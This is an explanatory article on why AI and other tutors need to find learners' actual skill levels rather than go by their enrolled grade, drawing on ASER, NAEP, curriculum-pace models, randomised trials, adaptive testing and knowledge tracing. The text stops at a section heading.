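# Aligning AI tutors to learners' actual levels rather than their enrolled grade

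## How far learners are from their enrolled grade

An AI tutor can start from a learner's enrolled grade, which is the one on the school register, or from their actual level, which is the grade whose material matches what they can do now. For many pupils these are years apart. Suppose a girl in grade 8 can add, subtract and multiply whole numbers easily, but gets lost in long division and has never understood fractions. Her actual level in mathematics is about grade 4. Her class is working on linear equations, which are grade-level content, meaning material the curriculum prescribes for her enrolled grade. A tutor that starts there leaves a curriculum mismatch of about four years between its lesson and her actual level.

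Her tutor may well be a language-model tutor, a program that teaches in conversation using a large language model. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, after which it can explain most school topics at most grades. They then adjust its replies through preference training. Raters compare two or more replies to the same message and pick the one they like better. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which reply raters will pick, and the developers adjust the language model until its replies score well with the reward model. A pupil's actual level affects this training only to the extent that it affects the raters' choices. Adaptive software, the older kind of computer tutor, usually selects each exercise from a fixed bank based on the learner's answers so far.

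### What children in rural India can read and calculate

Measuring how far children are from their enrolled grade requires testing what they can do. Pratham, an Indian education charity, does this in rural India through a household survey. A local organisation in each district carries out the survey. The *Annual Status of Education Report 2024* (ASER) covers 649,491 children in 17,997 villages.

Surveyors visit sampled homes and sit down with each child aged 5 to 16, one at a time. The reading test runs from letters to words, then to a simple paragraph at grade 1 difficulty and a short story at grade 2 difficulty. In arithmetic the child recognises numbers from 1 to 9, then numbers from 11 to 99, then tries a two-digit subtraction with borrowing and finally the division of a three-digit number by a one-digit number. The surveyor marks the highest step the child manages comfortably. Children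 in grade 2 and grade 8 face the same tasks, so their results fall on one ladder, and the method has stayed the same since 2006. (Teachers can use the same tool to place a child in a group.)

Testing children at home reaches those who are absent from school. Average attendance in government primary schools was 75.9% in 2024, so a test given in class on an ordinary day would miss about a quarter of the pupils, quite possibly the weakest quarter.

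In the latest round, in 2024, 44.8% of grade 5 pupils in government schools could read the grade 2 story, compared with 59.3% in private schools. About two thirds of children attend government schools, so roughly half of all grade 5 pupils could read it. Only 30.7% of grade 5 pupils could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, and even in grade 8 only 45.8% could. Lack of access to school explains little of this, since 98.1% of children aged 6 to 14 were enrolled. Pratham found that arithmetic levels were nonetheless the highest in over a decade.

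However, ASER has no text harder than the story, so it cannot distinguish a grade 8 pupil who reads at grade 3 level from one who reads at grade 8 level. Its figures therefore give a minimum for the number of older pupils working below their grade, but little indication of how far below they are.

### Other countries

The best-known international figure comes from the World Bank and the UNESCO Institute for Statistics, the statistical office of the UN's education agency. The World Bank's *Learning Poverty Measure* (2021) defines learning poverty as being unable to read and understand a simple text by age 10, and calculates it as

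LP = SD + (1 − SD) × LD

where SD is the share of primary-age children out of school and LD is the share of pupils at the end of primary who read below a minimum standard. If 10% of a country's children were out of school and half of the rest read below the standard, learning poverty would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50, or 55%.

The estimate was 53% for low- and middle-income countries together and 80% for poor countries. It relies heavily on modelling. It counts every out-of-school child as unable to read, and because the data came from 62 countries with 80% of the target population, it uses regional averages for the missing countries. Countries also test in different grades, from 4 to 6. The main limitation is the estimate's age. Its reference year is 2015, and the World Bank planned to replace it with one anchored in 2017. It is best used as a rough pre-pandemic baseline.

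More recent national surveys show little sign that the problem has gone away. Prokerala's *Literacy on paper, learning in crisis*, a news agency story from September 2026, reports that 50.2% of children aged 7 to 14 in a 2025 household survey in Bangladesh met the benchmark for foundational reading, up from 48.8% in 2019. Among grade 5 pupils the share was 62%, slightly lower than before.

Learners in rich countries also fall behind their enrolled grade. In the United States, the main evidence is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that representative samples of pupils take. Its lowest achievement standard is called Basic. In 2024, 24% of grade 4 pupils scored below Basic in mathematics, according to *Explore Results for the 2024 NAEP Mathematics Assessment* by NCES, the government statistics centre that runs the test. In reading, a third of grade 8 pupils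 scored below Basic, which the test's governing board, NAGB, noted was a record. For grade 12, Stanly Journal's *US high school students lose ground in math and reading* (2025) reports 45% below Basic in mathematics and 32% in reading. The grade 8 mathematics average hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, but scores rose among strong pupils and fell among weak ones, according to NAEP's *2024 Mathematics Grades 4 & 8*.

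These percentages can't be converted into years behind, because Basic is a standard of performance within a grade. NCES warns that even Proficient, the next standard up, does not mean "at grade level".

A separate NAEP series, the long-term trend, comes closer to describing particular skills. It samples pupils by age, and its newest results appeared in June 2026. According to NCES's *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026), 70% of 13-year-olds reached Level 250 in mathematics, which corresponds to an initial understanding of the four operations and the ability to solve one-step word problems. The other 30% fell short of this at an age when the curriculum is moving towards algebra. In reading, 42% fell short of Level 250, which involves searching a passage for specific information and relating its ideas. *After years of declines, young students show gains in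 reading and math* (Carrillo, 2026) notes that the weakest 13-year-olds have made no progress in mathematics since 1978. NAEP's *Scores for 9-year-olds improved in reading and mathematics in 2025* states that the two NAEP series use different questions and cannot be compared directly.

### The average gap and the spread

*Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) uses data that place each pupil at a grade level, which none of these surveys does. In November 2017, pupils in grades 1 to 8 at 40 government schools in Rajasthan, in northern India, took a diagnostic test, which is meant to find a learner's level rather than award a mark. The test was part of Mindspark, adaptive software that the schools were about to start using. The test adjusted its questions to each pupil's answers and assigned the pupil separate grade levels in mathematics and Hindi.

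The average grade 8 pupil performed at about a grade 4 level in mathematics. The shortfall had built up throughout school. Across grades, each additional year of enrolment was associated with an increase of only 0.41 of a grade level in mathematics and 0.73 in Hindi. At 0.41 a year, pupils would advance slightly less than three grade levels in mathematics between grade 1 and grade 8.

Pupils varied widely around that average. Across all 40 schools, those in grade 8 ranged from grade 2 to grade 8 level in mathematics. Muralidharan and Singh found that 79% of the variation in grade 8 mathematics, and 89% in Hindi, was within classrooms rather than between them. A grade 8 teacher in one of these schools would therefore typically have faced much of that range in a single room.

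The average and the spread call for different remedies. If every pupil in a grade 8 class were at grade 4 level, the school could teach them together from grade 4 textbooks. If the average were the same but pupils ranged from grade 2 to grade 8, a grade 4 lesson would be too hard for some and too easy for others, and someone would have to find out each pupil's level. A tutor that subtracted four years from everyone's enrolled grade would be right on average but would misjudge many pupils. The World Bank makes a related distinction. Besides the headcount of children below the reading standard, it calculates how far below they are on average and how unequally the shortfall is distributed among them, because two countries with the same headcount can need quite different policies.

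The Rajasthan results may not apply to other schools. The schools were larger and better equipped than most village primary schools, and the researchers' partner had picked them because they had room for a computer lab. The measured levels also depend on how the software's developer matched questions to grades. However, an earlier study of pupils in Delhi found nearly the same pattern in the middle grades. Muralidharan and Singh suspect that India's policy of promoting pupils whether or not they have mastered the year's work contributes to this pattern. They expect similar spreads in pupils' levels in many other countries but know of no comparable measurements.

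### One pupil, several levels

A single number is too crude a measure of an individual pupil's level. The average grade 8 pupil in Rajasthan was four grades behind in mathematics and two behind in Hindi. An overall level of grade 5 would be too high for that pupil in mathematics and too low in Hindi.

A pupil's level can also vary within a subject. Finding a common denominator, for example, is a prerequisite for adding 1/3 and 1/4. Two pupils may both test at grade 4 in mathematics but need different lessons, because one is secure in multiplication but struggles with fractions, while the other is comfortable with simple fractions but shaky on the times tables needed to find common denominators. A grade level summarizes a profile of skills. It is useful for describing a population or choosing a rough starting point, but a tutor has to work from the profile itself.

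A 13-year-old who works at grade 4 in mathematics differs from a 9-year-old in other ways, and may not have the same mathematical strengths and weaknesses as a 9-year-old with the same score. NAEP's *Performance-Level Results* cautions against assuming that pupils of different ages at the same performance level have equivalent skills.

### How trials measure learning

Much of the evidence on what helps such pupils comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose who gets a programme and who carries on as before. With enough participants, the two groups start out nearly alike, so a difference in later scores can be attributed to the programme. Researchers can randomise individual pupils or whole schools. In Rajasthan, Muralidharan and Singh paired 80 schools by district and enrolment, then randomly chose one school in each pair to get the software.

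Tests vary in length and difficulty, so trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores spread around their average. The Rajasthan software raised mathematics scores by 0.22 SD over 18 months. If scores follow a bell curve with a spread of one SD, that gain would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about its 59th percentile. The amount of schooling an SD represents depends on the setting. Pupils in the comparison schools gained 0.47 SD in mathematics over the same 18 months, so the software's effect was about half of their ordinary progress. Where pupils normally learn faster, the same effect would amount to less extra schooling. Studies also calculate the SD from different groups of pupils (in Rajasthan, grade 5 pupils at the start of the trial), so comparisons between trials are approximate.

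The headline result is usually the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a programme, counting pupils who never logged in along with those who logged in daily. Comparing heavy users with everyone else would be worse, because keen pupils tend to use a tutor more, and the comparison would mix the effect of their keenness with the effect of the tutor. But a good programme that few pupils use will show a small intention-to-treat effect.

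For pupils far below their enrolled grade, the choice of test matters as much as the design of the trial. A grade 8 examination contains few questions that a pupil at grade 3 can answer. If she climbs to grade 5 in a year, an excellent year, her mark may barely move. A vertical scale is a score scale that runs across grades so that growth of this kind shows up. Muralidharan and Singh built one by giving each grade its own booklet and overlapping the booklets, with typically about a third of the questions shared with the grade below and a third with the grade above. They then fitted a standard statistical model of how pupils answer questions, in which the probability of a correct answer is

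P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the pupil's skill, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates weaker pupils from stronger ones, and c is the chance that a very weak pupil gets it right, for instance by guessing. Skill and difficulty are measured on the same scale. Because a question has the same difficulty whoever answers it, the questions shared between booklets link them and put the scores of pupils in grade 3 and grade 8 on one scale.

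Scores reported on the same range of numbers are not necessarily comparable across ages. NAEP's long-term trend assessment uses one 0 to 500 scale for 9-year-olds and 13-year-olds and gives some questions to more than one age group, but NAEP states that the data do not support comparing performance across ages.

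## Why teaching above a learner's level produces little learning

A pupil whose class is working several grades above her level often learns little from the lessons. The usual explanation involves working memory, the small store in which people hold whatever they are thinking about. Hwa, Kaffenberger and Silberstein's *Aligning Levels of Instruction with Goals and the Needs of Students (ALIGNS)* explains that working memory can handle very little new material at once, but much more when the material builds on knowledge already in long-term memory. A pupil without that knowledge may fail at the task. Or she may complete it but remember it wrongly, or not at all, because following the steps took up all her attention.

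Suppose the grade 8 girl who never understood fractions has to solve 2x/3 = 8. She can copy the teacher's steps, multiply by 3, divide by 2 and write down x = 12. Her work will be correct, but she still won't know what two thirds of something is, and she will probably be lost when the next equation has a different form. Work that is too easy also teaches little. For example, a child who already reads words gains nothing from naming letters. The useful tasks are between these extremes, where a child can succeed with help but not yet alone. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called this range the zone of proximal development.

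Where many pupils are outside that zone, one would expect them to attend school for years and learn hardly anything. Pritchett and Beatty (2012), in *The Negative Consequences of Overambitious Curricula in Developing Countries*, found this in three sets of Indian tests in which successive grades answered the same simple questions. Of the children who couldn't answer a typical question at the start of a school year, roughly seven in eight still couldn't at the end. This is a net figure, and it comes mostly from comparing different children in neighbouring grades. Hwa and colleagues report that in Indonesia the share of children who could answer a set of basic mathematics questions rose every year until grade 6 and then levelled off. More recently, *Cohort Profile Update*, an overview of the Young Lives study of children in four developing countries, reports no improvement in reading comprehension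 between ages 15 and 22 in India, although more young people were finishing secondary school.

Pritchett and Beatty put much of the blame on the curriculum. In Punjab, Pakistan, third graders were supposed to add fractions, but only 19% could do so, and only 65% could add single digits. In Rajasthan, grade 1 pupils were supposed to read a chapter written as a story, but by the end of grade 3 fewer than 40% could read simple two-letter words. India's "minimum" standards for grade 5 included converting fractions to percentages, but in a study in Andhra Pradesh only 48% of grade 5 pupils could name the fraction of a figure that was shaded.

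These comparisons are between pupils and the official curriculum, so they show a mismatch in the classroom only if teachers follow that curriculum. As evidence that they do, Pritchett and Beatty draw on accounts such as that of Rukmini Banerji of Pratham, who wrote in 2000 that teachers feel accountable for finishing the syllabus and concentrate on the children who can cope with it.

### A model of one year's teaching

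To work out what such a mismatch would do, Pritchett and Beatty built a small mathematical model. It puts learners and lessons on one scale of skill, much as a vertical scale does with pupils and test questions. A lesson has a centre c, the skill level at which learners gain most from it. It also has a peak gain h, which is how much those learners gain, and a range r, the width of the band of skill within which anyone gains anything. A learner at skill s gains

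gain = h − (h / (r/2)) × |s − c|

if s is within r/2 of c, and nothing otherwise. Plotted against skill, the gain is a triangle with its tip at c. The model treats a whole school year as one long lesson.

Pritchett and Beatty use the scale of the big international tests, on which rich countries average 500 with a standard deviation of 100. They set h, the gain at the centre, at 66 points and r, the full width of the range in which students learn, at 330. The gain therefore falls by 0.4 points for every point of distance from the centre and reaches zero at a distance of 165.

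In one example, a grade 5 class has an average skill of 340, and one of the weakest pupils is at 300. If the teacher centres the year's lessons on 340, this pupil is 40 points from the centre and gains 66 − 0.4 × 40 = 50 points. If the teacher centres them on 460, the distance is 160 and the pupil gains 66 − 0.4 × 160 = 2 points. The average pupil's gain drops from 66 to 18. Even a strong pupil at 380 gains 34 points instead of 50, because 460 is too hard for the whole class.

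### How a fast curriculum widens the gap

The damage builds up over several years. Suppose the average child enters grade 1 at 100 points and grade 1 lessons are centred there. The centre then moves up by a fixed number of points each year, called the pace of the curriculum. At a pace of 90, a child who starts at 100 progresses as follows, with figures rounded.

| Grade | Centre of lessons | Child's skill at start of year | Gap | Gain during year |
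|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66 |
| 2 | 190 | 166 | 24 | 56 |
| 3 | 280 | 222 | 58 | 43 |
| 4 | 370 | 265 | 105 | 24 |
| 5 | 460 | 290 | 170 | 0 |

The child does nothing differently from one year to the next. The curriculum moves 90 points a year and even a perfectly placed learner gains only 66, so a gap opens in grade 2. A child who is behind then gains less than 66, which widens the gap further. For a learner who is behind but still within range, the equation gives

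next year's gap = 1.4 × this year's gap + (pace − 66)

By grade 5 the child is out of range and stops learning, although school continues.

Pritchett and Beatty simulated this process for whole populations of pupils. At a curriculum pace of 60, which roughly matches what pupils can learn in a year, the average grade 8 score was about 500. It fell to 447 at a pace of 70, about 337 at 80 and 279 at 90. At a pace of 80, only a fifth of pupils were still learning anything in grade 8. If two countries started with identical children and teaching ability, the one with the more ambitious curriculum could end up more than 200 points behind.

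A curriculum that is too slow reduces learning much less than one that is too fast. At a pace of 50, the grade 8 average was 483, a loss of only 17 points. The loss is small because a learner who starts at the centre moves ahead of the lessons, and being ahead reduces each year's gain. The lead levels off at about 40 points, where the learner gains 50 points a year, as much as the curriculum advances. When the curriculum is too fast, being behind also reduces each year's gain, so the gap grows faster every year.

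Even with a pace of 60 in the gap equation, a child more than 15 points below the centre falls further behind, slowly at first, while a child less than 15 points below catches up. Weak preparation for school therefore greatly reduces later learning in the model. When Pritchett and Beatty lowered the average starting skill from 100 to 60 and kept the curriculum the same, the grade 8 average fell from 501 to 287.

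A successor model by Kaffenberger and Pritchett (2021), in *A Structured Model of the Dynamics of Student Learning in Developing Countries*, also simulates the gains from matching teaching more closely to learners' levels. In the model, slowing the curriculum so that more children can keep up adds the equivalent of 1.6 years of schooling by grade 10. Widening the range of skill levels that can learn from a given lesson adds about one year.

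### What the simulation can establish

Pritchett and Beatty's simulation shows that a curriculum that moves too fast could on its own produce differences as large as those between rich and poor countries. But they chose the parameters h and r so that a well-paced curriculum would reproduce a rich country's results, then gave the poor country the same values. They write that a simulation "does not prove anything", and other assumptions can also produce flat learning.

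The most obvious alternative explanation is poor teaching at every level, which in the model means a smaller h. Lowering h from 66 to 56, and narrowing the range in proportion, cuts the grade 8 average from 500 to 433 even if the curriculum slows down to match. If the curriculum stays at 60, the average falls to 381. Poor teaching and an overambitious curriculum are hard to separate because a pace that suits good teachers is too fast for bad ones. But teachers' ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. J-PAL's *National study in Zambia finds a focus on teaching the basics* reports that ordinary government teachers raised their pupils' results in a national programme that focused on the basics.

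Teacher absence would have a similar effect to poor teaching. In a trial in Andhra Pradesh that Pritchett and Beatty discuss, regular teachers were away 26.8% of the time and locally hired contract teachers 16.3%. The contract teachers had much less training and cost a fifth as much, but their pupils learned about as much. Pritchett and Beatty doubt that ten extra percentage points of attendance could make up for the missing training. They suggest that contract teachers were freer to depart from the syllabus and teach what their pupils needed. This is plausible, but they cite no measurements of the level at which either group taught, and the contract teachers may have worked harder.

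Another difficulty is that countries already differ widely after a few years of school, when a fast pace has had little time to do harm. *A structured model of the dynamics of student learning in developing countries*, the journal version of Kaffenberger and Pritchett's successor model, reports that among young women who left school after three years, the share who can read a simple sentence ranges from almost zero in some countries to over 60% in others. After three years, the child in the table is at 265, compared with 292 at a pace of 60. The large differences in reading probably reflect how prepared children were when they started and how well they were taught, unless the grade 1 curriculum was already far too hard. Singh (2015) likewise found that differences in number skills between Ethiopia, India, Peru and Vietnam existed at age 5, before school, and grew substantially by age 8.

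Within a country, the model implies that the learning gap between stronger and weaker pupils should widen as long as the stronger ones can still follow the lessons. The evidence is mixed. Young Lives (2026), reviewing its own findings, cites some research in which early disadvantages grow over time and some in which gaps in cognitive skills appear before school and then stay fairly stable throughout childhood.

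### If the curve is not a triangle

Pritchett and Beatty chose a triangle to keep the arithmetic simple, and they maintain that their main findings do not depend on it. This is true of the direction of the result. If the curriculum advances faster than the peak gain, the gap grows every year by at least the difference between them, whatever the shape of the curve, and eventually exceeds any fixed range.

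How soon this happens depends heavily on the curve's shape. Suppose the curve were a rectangle with the same height and width, so that everyone within 165 points of the centre gained the full 66. At a pace of 90, the child in the table would gain the full 66 points a year until the end of grade 7, enter grade 8 at 562 instead of 290, and then abruptly stop learning. With a bell-shaped curve, learning would dwindle but never quite reach zero. The curve could also fall faster on one side of the centre than on the other.

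These differences matter a lot to anyone deciding what to teach a particular learner. A lesson one grade too hard might not reduce learning at all under a rectangle, but any error in choosing the level reduces it under a triangle.

### Child skill and school difficulty in three countries

In *Too Hard, Too Easy, or Just Right*, Castro and Villacorta (2025) followed children in Peru, India and Vietnam over several years, using test scores and years of schooling to see who gained most from school. They found that the effect of schooling depended on how well a child's skill matched the complexity of what the school taught. In the Peruvian data, the effect could follow an inverted U. Children with more skill in early childhood got more out of schooling up to the point where their skill matched the school, and less beyond that point.

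Simply comparing children who have more schooling with those who have less would be misleading, because the two groups probably differ in other ways, such as how much help they get at home. In an earlier working paper on the Peruvian data, Castro and Villacorta (2020) addressed this with a version of the Arellano–Bond estimator. The standard form of this method uses the change in each child's score between rounds of testing, which removes the influence of anything about the child or family that stays constant. This creates a new problem, because a lucky score in one round makes the next change look smaller. The method therefore uses scores from still earlier rounds to isolate the part of a child's past skill unrelated to that luck. It works only if chance influences on one score do not carry over into the next.

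The working paper found the same turning point. Extra skill raised the effect of schooling when school was above the child's level and lowered it when school was below that level. This pattern is good evidence against the views that all children learn about the same amount from a year of school and that stronger children always learn more. It fits the triangle, but it would fit a bell curve equally well. The researchers also used scores and years of schooling and did not observe lessons, so they inferred "complexity" from how much children of different skill learned.

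### Textbooks in Kenya

In 1996, a randomised trial in rural Kenya gave 25 primary schools the official English and mathematics textbooks for their upper grades, with 75 other schools as the initial comparison group. Before the trial, only about one in six pupils in grades 3 to 5 had these textbooks. *Many Children Left Behind?* (Glewwe, Kremer and Moulin, 2007) found that the books did not raise the average pupil's test scores, but did help pupils who had scored well before the trial. After a year, the gain was 0.22 SD for the top fifth and 0.14 SD for the next fifth, though the second figure is statistically weak.

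In the model, a textbook is something that raises h. How much of the improvement reaches a learner depends on distance from the centre, and the share is

1 − |s − c| / (r/2)

A learner at the centre of the range gets the full learning gain, h, while one who is 100 points away gets about 40% of it and one outside the range gets nothing. Pritchett and Beatty simulated a 10-point rise in h in grade 4. At a curriculum pace of 60, the weakest fifth of pupils gained 0.26 SD and the strongest fifth gained 0.33 SD. At a pace of 80, the gains were 0.05 and 0.21 SD. If a curriculum is far above most pupils' level, better materials for it will mostly help those who are already doing well, as happened in Kenya.

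Language complicates this interpretation. The textbooks were in English, most pupils' third language, and Glewwe and colleagues report that many pupils could not read them. A pupil might have been able to do the mathematics and still have learned nothing from the book. In the model's terms, a learner is out of range whether the content is too hard or the language is unreadable, but the first problem calls for an easier book and the second for a translation. It is unclear from the trial how many pupils had each problem. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and collects such trials, concludes that better-suited materials might help more pupils, but the trial did not test this.

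The breakdown by earlier score also deserves some caution. Pritchett and Beatty recount that the researchers arrived at this explanation only gradually, after finding that the average result was zero. Researchers who look for a group that benefited will sometimes find one by chance. But the effect here rises steadily with earlier scores, and differences in what the pupils could read are an obvious explanation.

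### Tanzania's narrower curriculum

Tanzania tried the remedy that follows from the model. In 2015 the government rewrote the curriculum for grades 1 and 2 to concentrate on reading, writing and arithmetic. Schools had to spend almost 80% of teaching time in those grades on basic numeracy and on literacy in Kiswahili, the national language, and they stopped teaching other subjects such as English. Atuhurra writes in a blog post that the reform reduced the amount of content and slowed the pace of teaching.

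In *Back to the Basics*, Rodriguez-Segura and Mbiti (2022) found that learning improved under the curriculum reform. They used the scores of pupils tested more than once. Because the reform reached some grades and cohorts before others, they could compare the change in scores among pupils under the new curriculum with the change among other pupils. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all pupils equally, such as a national shortage of teachers, but it assumes that the two groups' scores would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

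This reform is the closest thing to a direct test of slowing down, because a government changed the curriculum itself. But it also gave pupils many more hours of reading and arithmetic, which would probably have raised scores even if the lessons had been no easier. Better teacher training is a less likely explanation. *Accountability Relationships in 3Rs Curriculum Reform Implementation* (Komba and Shukia, 2021) found that money for training was short, so only a few teachers received any, and for only a few days. Some of the improvement may also have come from teaching in Kiswahili instead of spending time on English.

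The reform also applied equally to every pupil in a grade. In the model, it lowered the level on which a class's lessons were centred, which helps most when pupils are at similar levels. In classes as mixed as those in Rajasthan, lessons centred on any single level would still be far too easy or too hard for some pupils.

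## Finding a learner's actual level

The enrolled grade is a reasonable first guess at a learner's actual level, provided the tutor then checks it. Suppose a tutor starts with a 90% probability that a new grade 8 pupil works at grade 8 level and a 10% probability that she works at grade 4 level. It sets her a question of middling difficulty, which learners at grade 8 level get wrong 10% of the time and learners at grade 4 level get wrong 80% of the time. The chance that she is at grade 8 level and answers wrongly is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, and the chance that she is at grade 4 level and answers wrongly is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. If she does answer wrongly, the probability that she is at grade 8 level falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.08), or 53%. A second wrong answer lowers it to about 12%, and a third to less than 2%.

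A wrong answer is eight times as likely from a grade 4 learner as from a grade 8 learner, so by Bayes' rule each one divides the odds on grade 8 by eight. A tutor that began 99% sure of grade 8 would be only 16% sure after three wrong answers. A tutor can therefore correct a bad first guess with a few questions, but only if it asks them. Asking "Does that make sense?" hardly helps, because pupils at both levels are likely to say yes.

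The calculation assumes that each wrong answer is separate evidence. If the pupil got both questions wrong because she didn't know the word "remainder", the second wrong answer adds little evidence.

### The ASER test

The simplest way to measure a learner's level instead of guessing it takes one adult, a sheet of paper and seven or eight minutes. Every child in Pratham's household survey starts the reading test with a grade 1 paragraph. Under the rules in *ASER 2024 assessment tasks* (2024), from Pratham's research unit, ASER Centre, a child passes if she reads the paragraph as sentences rather than a string of words and makes no more than three mistakes. A child who passes then tries a grade 2 story, which has the same pass mark.

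A child who fails the paragraph reads any five words from a list. If she gets at least four right, she tries the paragraph again, and the surveyor marks her at word level only if she still struggles with it. If she gets fewer than four right, she moves down to letters, where a similar rule applies. The arithmetic test starts with two subtraction problems. A child who solves both goes on to division, and one who misses either goes down to recognising numbers. Surveyors let a child retry a problem after a careless mistake.

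Each child therefore attempts only two or three of the four tasks in a subject. The test leaves out addition and multiplication because, in Pratham's experience, almost every child who can subtract with borrowing can also add with carrying, and similarly, children who can divide can usually multiply. ASER Centre's *Frequently Asked Questions about ASER 2024* (2024) reports that children usually get the same level when the same examiner or a different one retests them.

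The test places each child at one of five levels in each subject, starting with beginner. This is enough to sort children into groups for teaching the basics, but too coarse for planning one pupil's lessons. The grade 8 girl who gets lost in long division and never understood fractions would probably be placed at subtraction level. The surveyor would not record which step of the division she got wrong, and the test contains no fractions.

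### Adaptive tests

A computer can branch in the same way through hundreds of questions. To do so it can use item response theory, the family of models that includes the formula behind the Rajasthan vertical scale. The simplest version, the Rasch model, drops the guessing term and treats every question as equally good at separating weak pupils from strong ones:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A pupil whose skill (θ) equals a question's difficulty (b) has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Her chance is 73% if her skill is one unit above the difficulty and 5% if it is three units below.

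After each answer the computer re-estimates θ, looking for the value that best fits all the answers so far. It then picks the unused question that carries the most information about θ at that estimate. In the Rasch model a question's information is

I = P × (1 − P)

which is largest, at 0.25, when P is 50%. The rule therefore amounts to choosing the question whose difficulty is closest to the pupil's estimated skill. The standard error of the estimate, its typical size of error, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

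A standard error of half a unit requires a total information of 4, which 16 perfectly matched questions would provide. The test would need 45 questions if the pupil had a 90% chance of answering each one correctly, and nearly 90 if her level were three units below the difficulty of every question, as it might be for a pupil far behind taking a grade 8 examination.

An adaptive test avoids this only if its question bank includes easy enough questions, and each question's difficulty has to be estimated from many earlier pupils' answers. If a pupil gets the first few questions wrong, the best-fitting ability estimate (θ) is minus infinity, so test designers usually add an assumption about where pupils are likely to be. If they centre that assumption on the enrolled grade and keep the test short, a weak pupil's estimate will be too high. An adaptive test like Mindspark's in Rajasthan gives a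 good starting point in a subject but does not show which skills the pupil is missing.

### Knowledge tracing

An adaptive test treats the pupil's skill as fixed while the test lasts, whereas a tutor hopes to change it. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, keeps a separate running probability, K, that the pupil has mastered each skill. It allows for slips, where a pupil who has the skill answers wrongly (probability s), and for guesses, where a pupil who lacks it answers correctly (probability g). The update is

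after a right answer: K′ = K(1 − s) / [K(1 − s) + (1 − K)g]

after a wrong answer: K′ = Ks / [Ks + (1 − K)(1 − g)]

The pupil may also have learned something from the attempt, with probability t, so the probability before the next question is

K′ + (1 − K′)t

The enrolled-grade example at the start of this section used the wrong-answer line with K = 0.9, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2. If s and g stay the same and t = 0.1, a pupil who starts at 50% moves to 84% after a right answer and to 20% after a wrong one.

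The method takes a series of right and wrong answers, each tagged with a skill, and produces a profile of the learner's skills instead of a single level. Someone has to list the skills first, and a poor list causes errors that are hard to notice. In their survey of the field, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn that estimates built on skills that are wrong or too broad can be consistent with one another and still be educationally wrong. For example, if "fractions" is one skill, a pupil who can compare fractions but not add them will get a middling probability that describes neither ability.

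### Prerequisite maps

Knowledge tracing can show that a pupil hasn't mastered adding unlike fractions, but not why. A prerequisite map links each skill to the skills it depends on, so a tutor can look for the cause by testing common denominators and then, if she fails those too, times tables. Teaching should start with a skill she lacks but whose prerequisites she has all mastered.

Errors add up. If the tutor judges each skill correctly 90% of the time, it will get four skills in a row right only 66% of the time, so one question per skill is too few. The map may also be wrong. Experts usually draw it by hand, which is slow. Language models could speed this up, but their drafts would probably need checking. *OmniEdu* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each answered just under half of K12-Bench exactly right. K12-Bench tests how well models know the structure of a school curriculum,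 including prerequisites. The best model, which its developers had fine-tuned on educational material, reached 63%. Scores that give partial credit were above 70% for all three, so a model's draft would probably still be useful.

In *RPKT*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a language model map prerequisites during the conversation. Their system, Recursive Prerequisite Knowledge Tracing, takes a learner's question, an education level and a maximum depth. GPT-4o picks out the main concepts behind the question, and the learner marks each one "know" or "don't know". For each unknown concept, GPT-4o lists two to four prerequisites, which the learner also marks. This repeats until the system reaches the maximum depth or a concept so basic that it needs no prerequisites. The system then writes an explanation that starts from what the learner knows.

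In the one demonstration, the question was how backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, works. The first concepts included gradient descent, which the user marked unknown, so the system went down to derivatives and then to limits. This is a plausible route from a computing question to a gap in school mathematics, and nobody had to map the prerequisites beforehand. The route could be long for a real beginner. With four concepts at each step and three levels, someone who knew none of them might have to mark 84 concepts.

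A bigger weakness is that the system relies on learners to judge their own knowledge. Tang and colleagues built it because learners overestimate what they understand and cannot name the prerequisites they are missing. The system lists prerequisites for them, but they can still overestimate how well they know each one. A pupil who has heard of common denominators may well mark them "know", and the system will then never look at the prerequisites for that topic. Replacing each "know" button with a short question would be a better check. The system also doesn't check the education level it is given, and if that level comes from the enrolled grade, the model may suggest the wrong prerequisites. The system has not yet been tested with learners, which Tang and colleagues name as the next step.

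### Wrong answers that reveal a misconception

A wrong answer to a well-designed question can show what the learner misunderstands. Eedi, a British mathematics platform, writes multiple-choice questions with one right option and three wrong ones, and links each wrong option to a named misconception. According to Eedi's *Launched*, which announces a trial of its AI tutor, the tutor receives the linked misconception along with the question.

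One such question asks for 7² and offers 14, 72, 77 and 49. A pupil who picks 14 has probably doubled 7 instead of squaring it, but she may have multiplied the base by the exponent, which gives the same answer. The question comes from *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), where a human tutor chose the first explanation and a language model chose the second. Asking for 7³ would distinguish the two, since doubling still gives 14 but multiplying by the exponent gives 21. A single wrong option often fits more than one misconception, and a tutor may need a follow-up question to choose between them.

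A pupil who guesses at random from four options will be wrong three times in four, and each time the system will attribute to her a misconception she may not have. Slips have the same effect. Mitton and colleagues note that models trained to predict which wrong option a pupil will choose often peak at around 65 to 70% accuracy, partly because the answers alone do not show whether a pupil guessed or slipped.

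A pupil can also reach the right option by faulty reasoning. A language model can look for this if the pupil explains her answer. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash caught 83.6% of such cases and correctly passed 94% of sound answers. On another set-up, in *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), it caught 70.5% and wrongly flagged 8.9% of sound answers. That test contained 2,221 sound answers and only 61 hidden misconceptions, so the model would have flagged about 43 real misconceptions and nearly 200 sound answers. It is therefore better to follow up a flagged right answer with another question than to reteach the topic.

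### Tracing knowledge through a conversation

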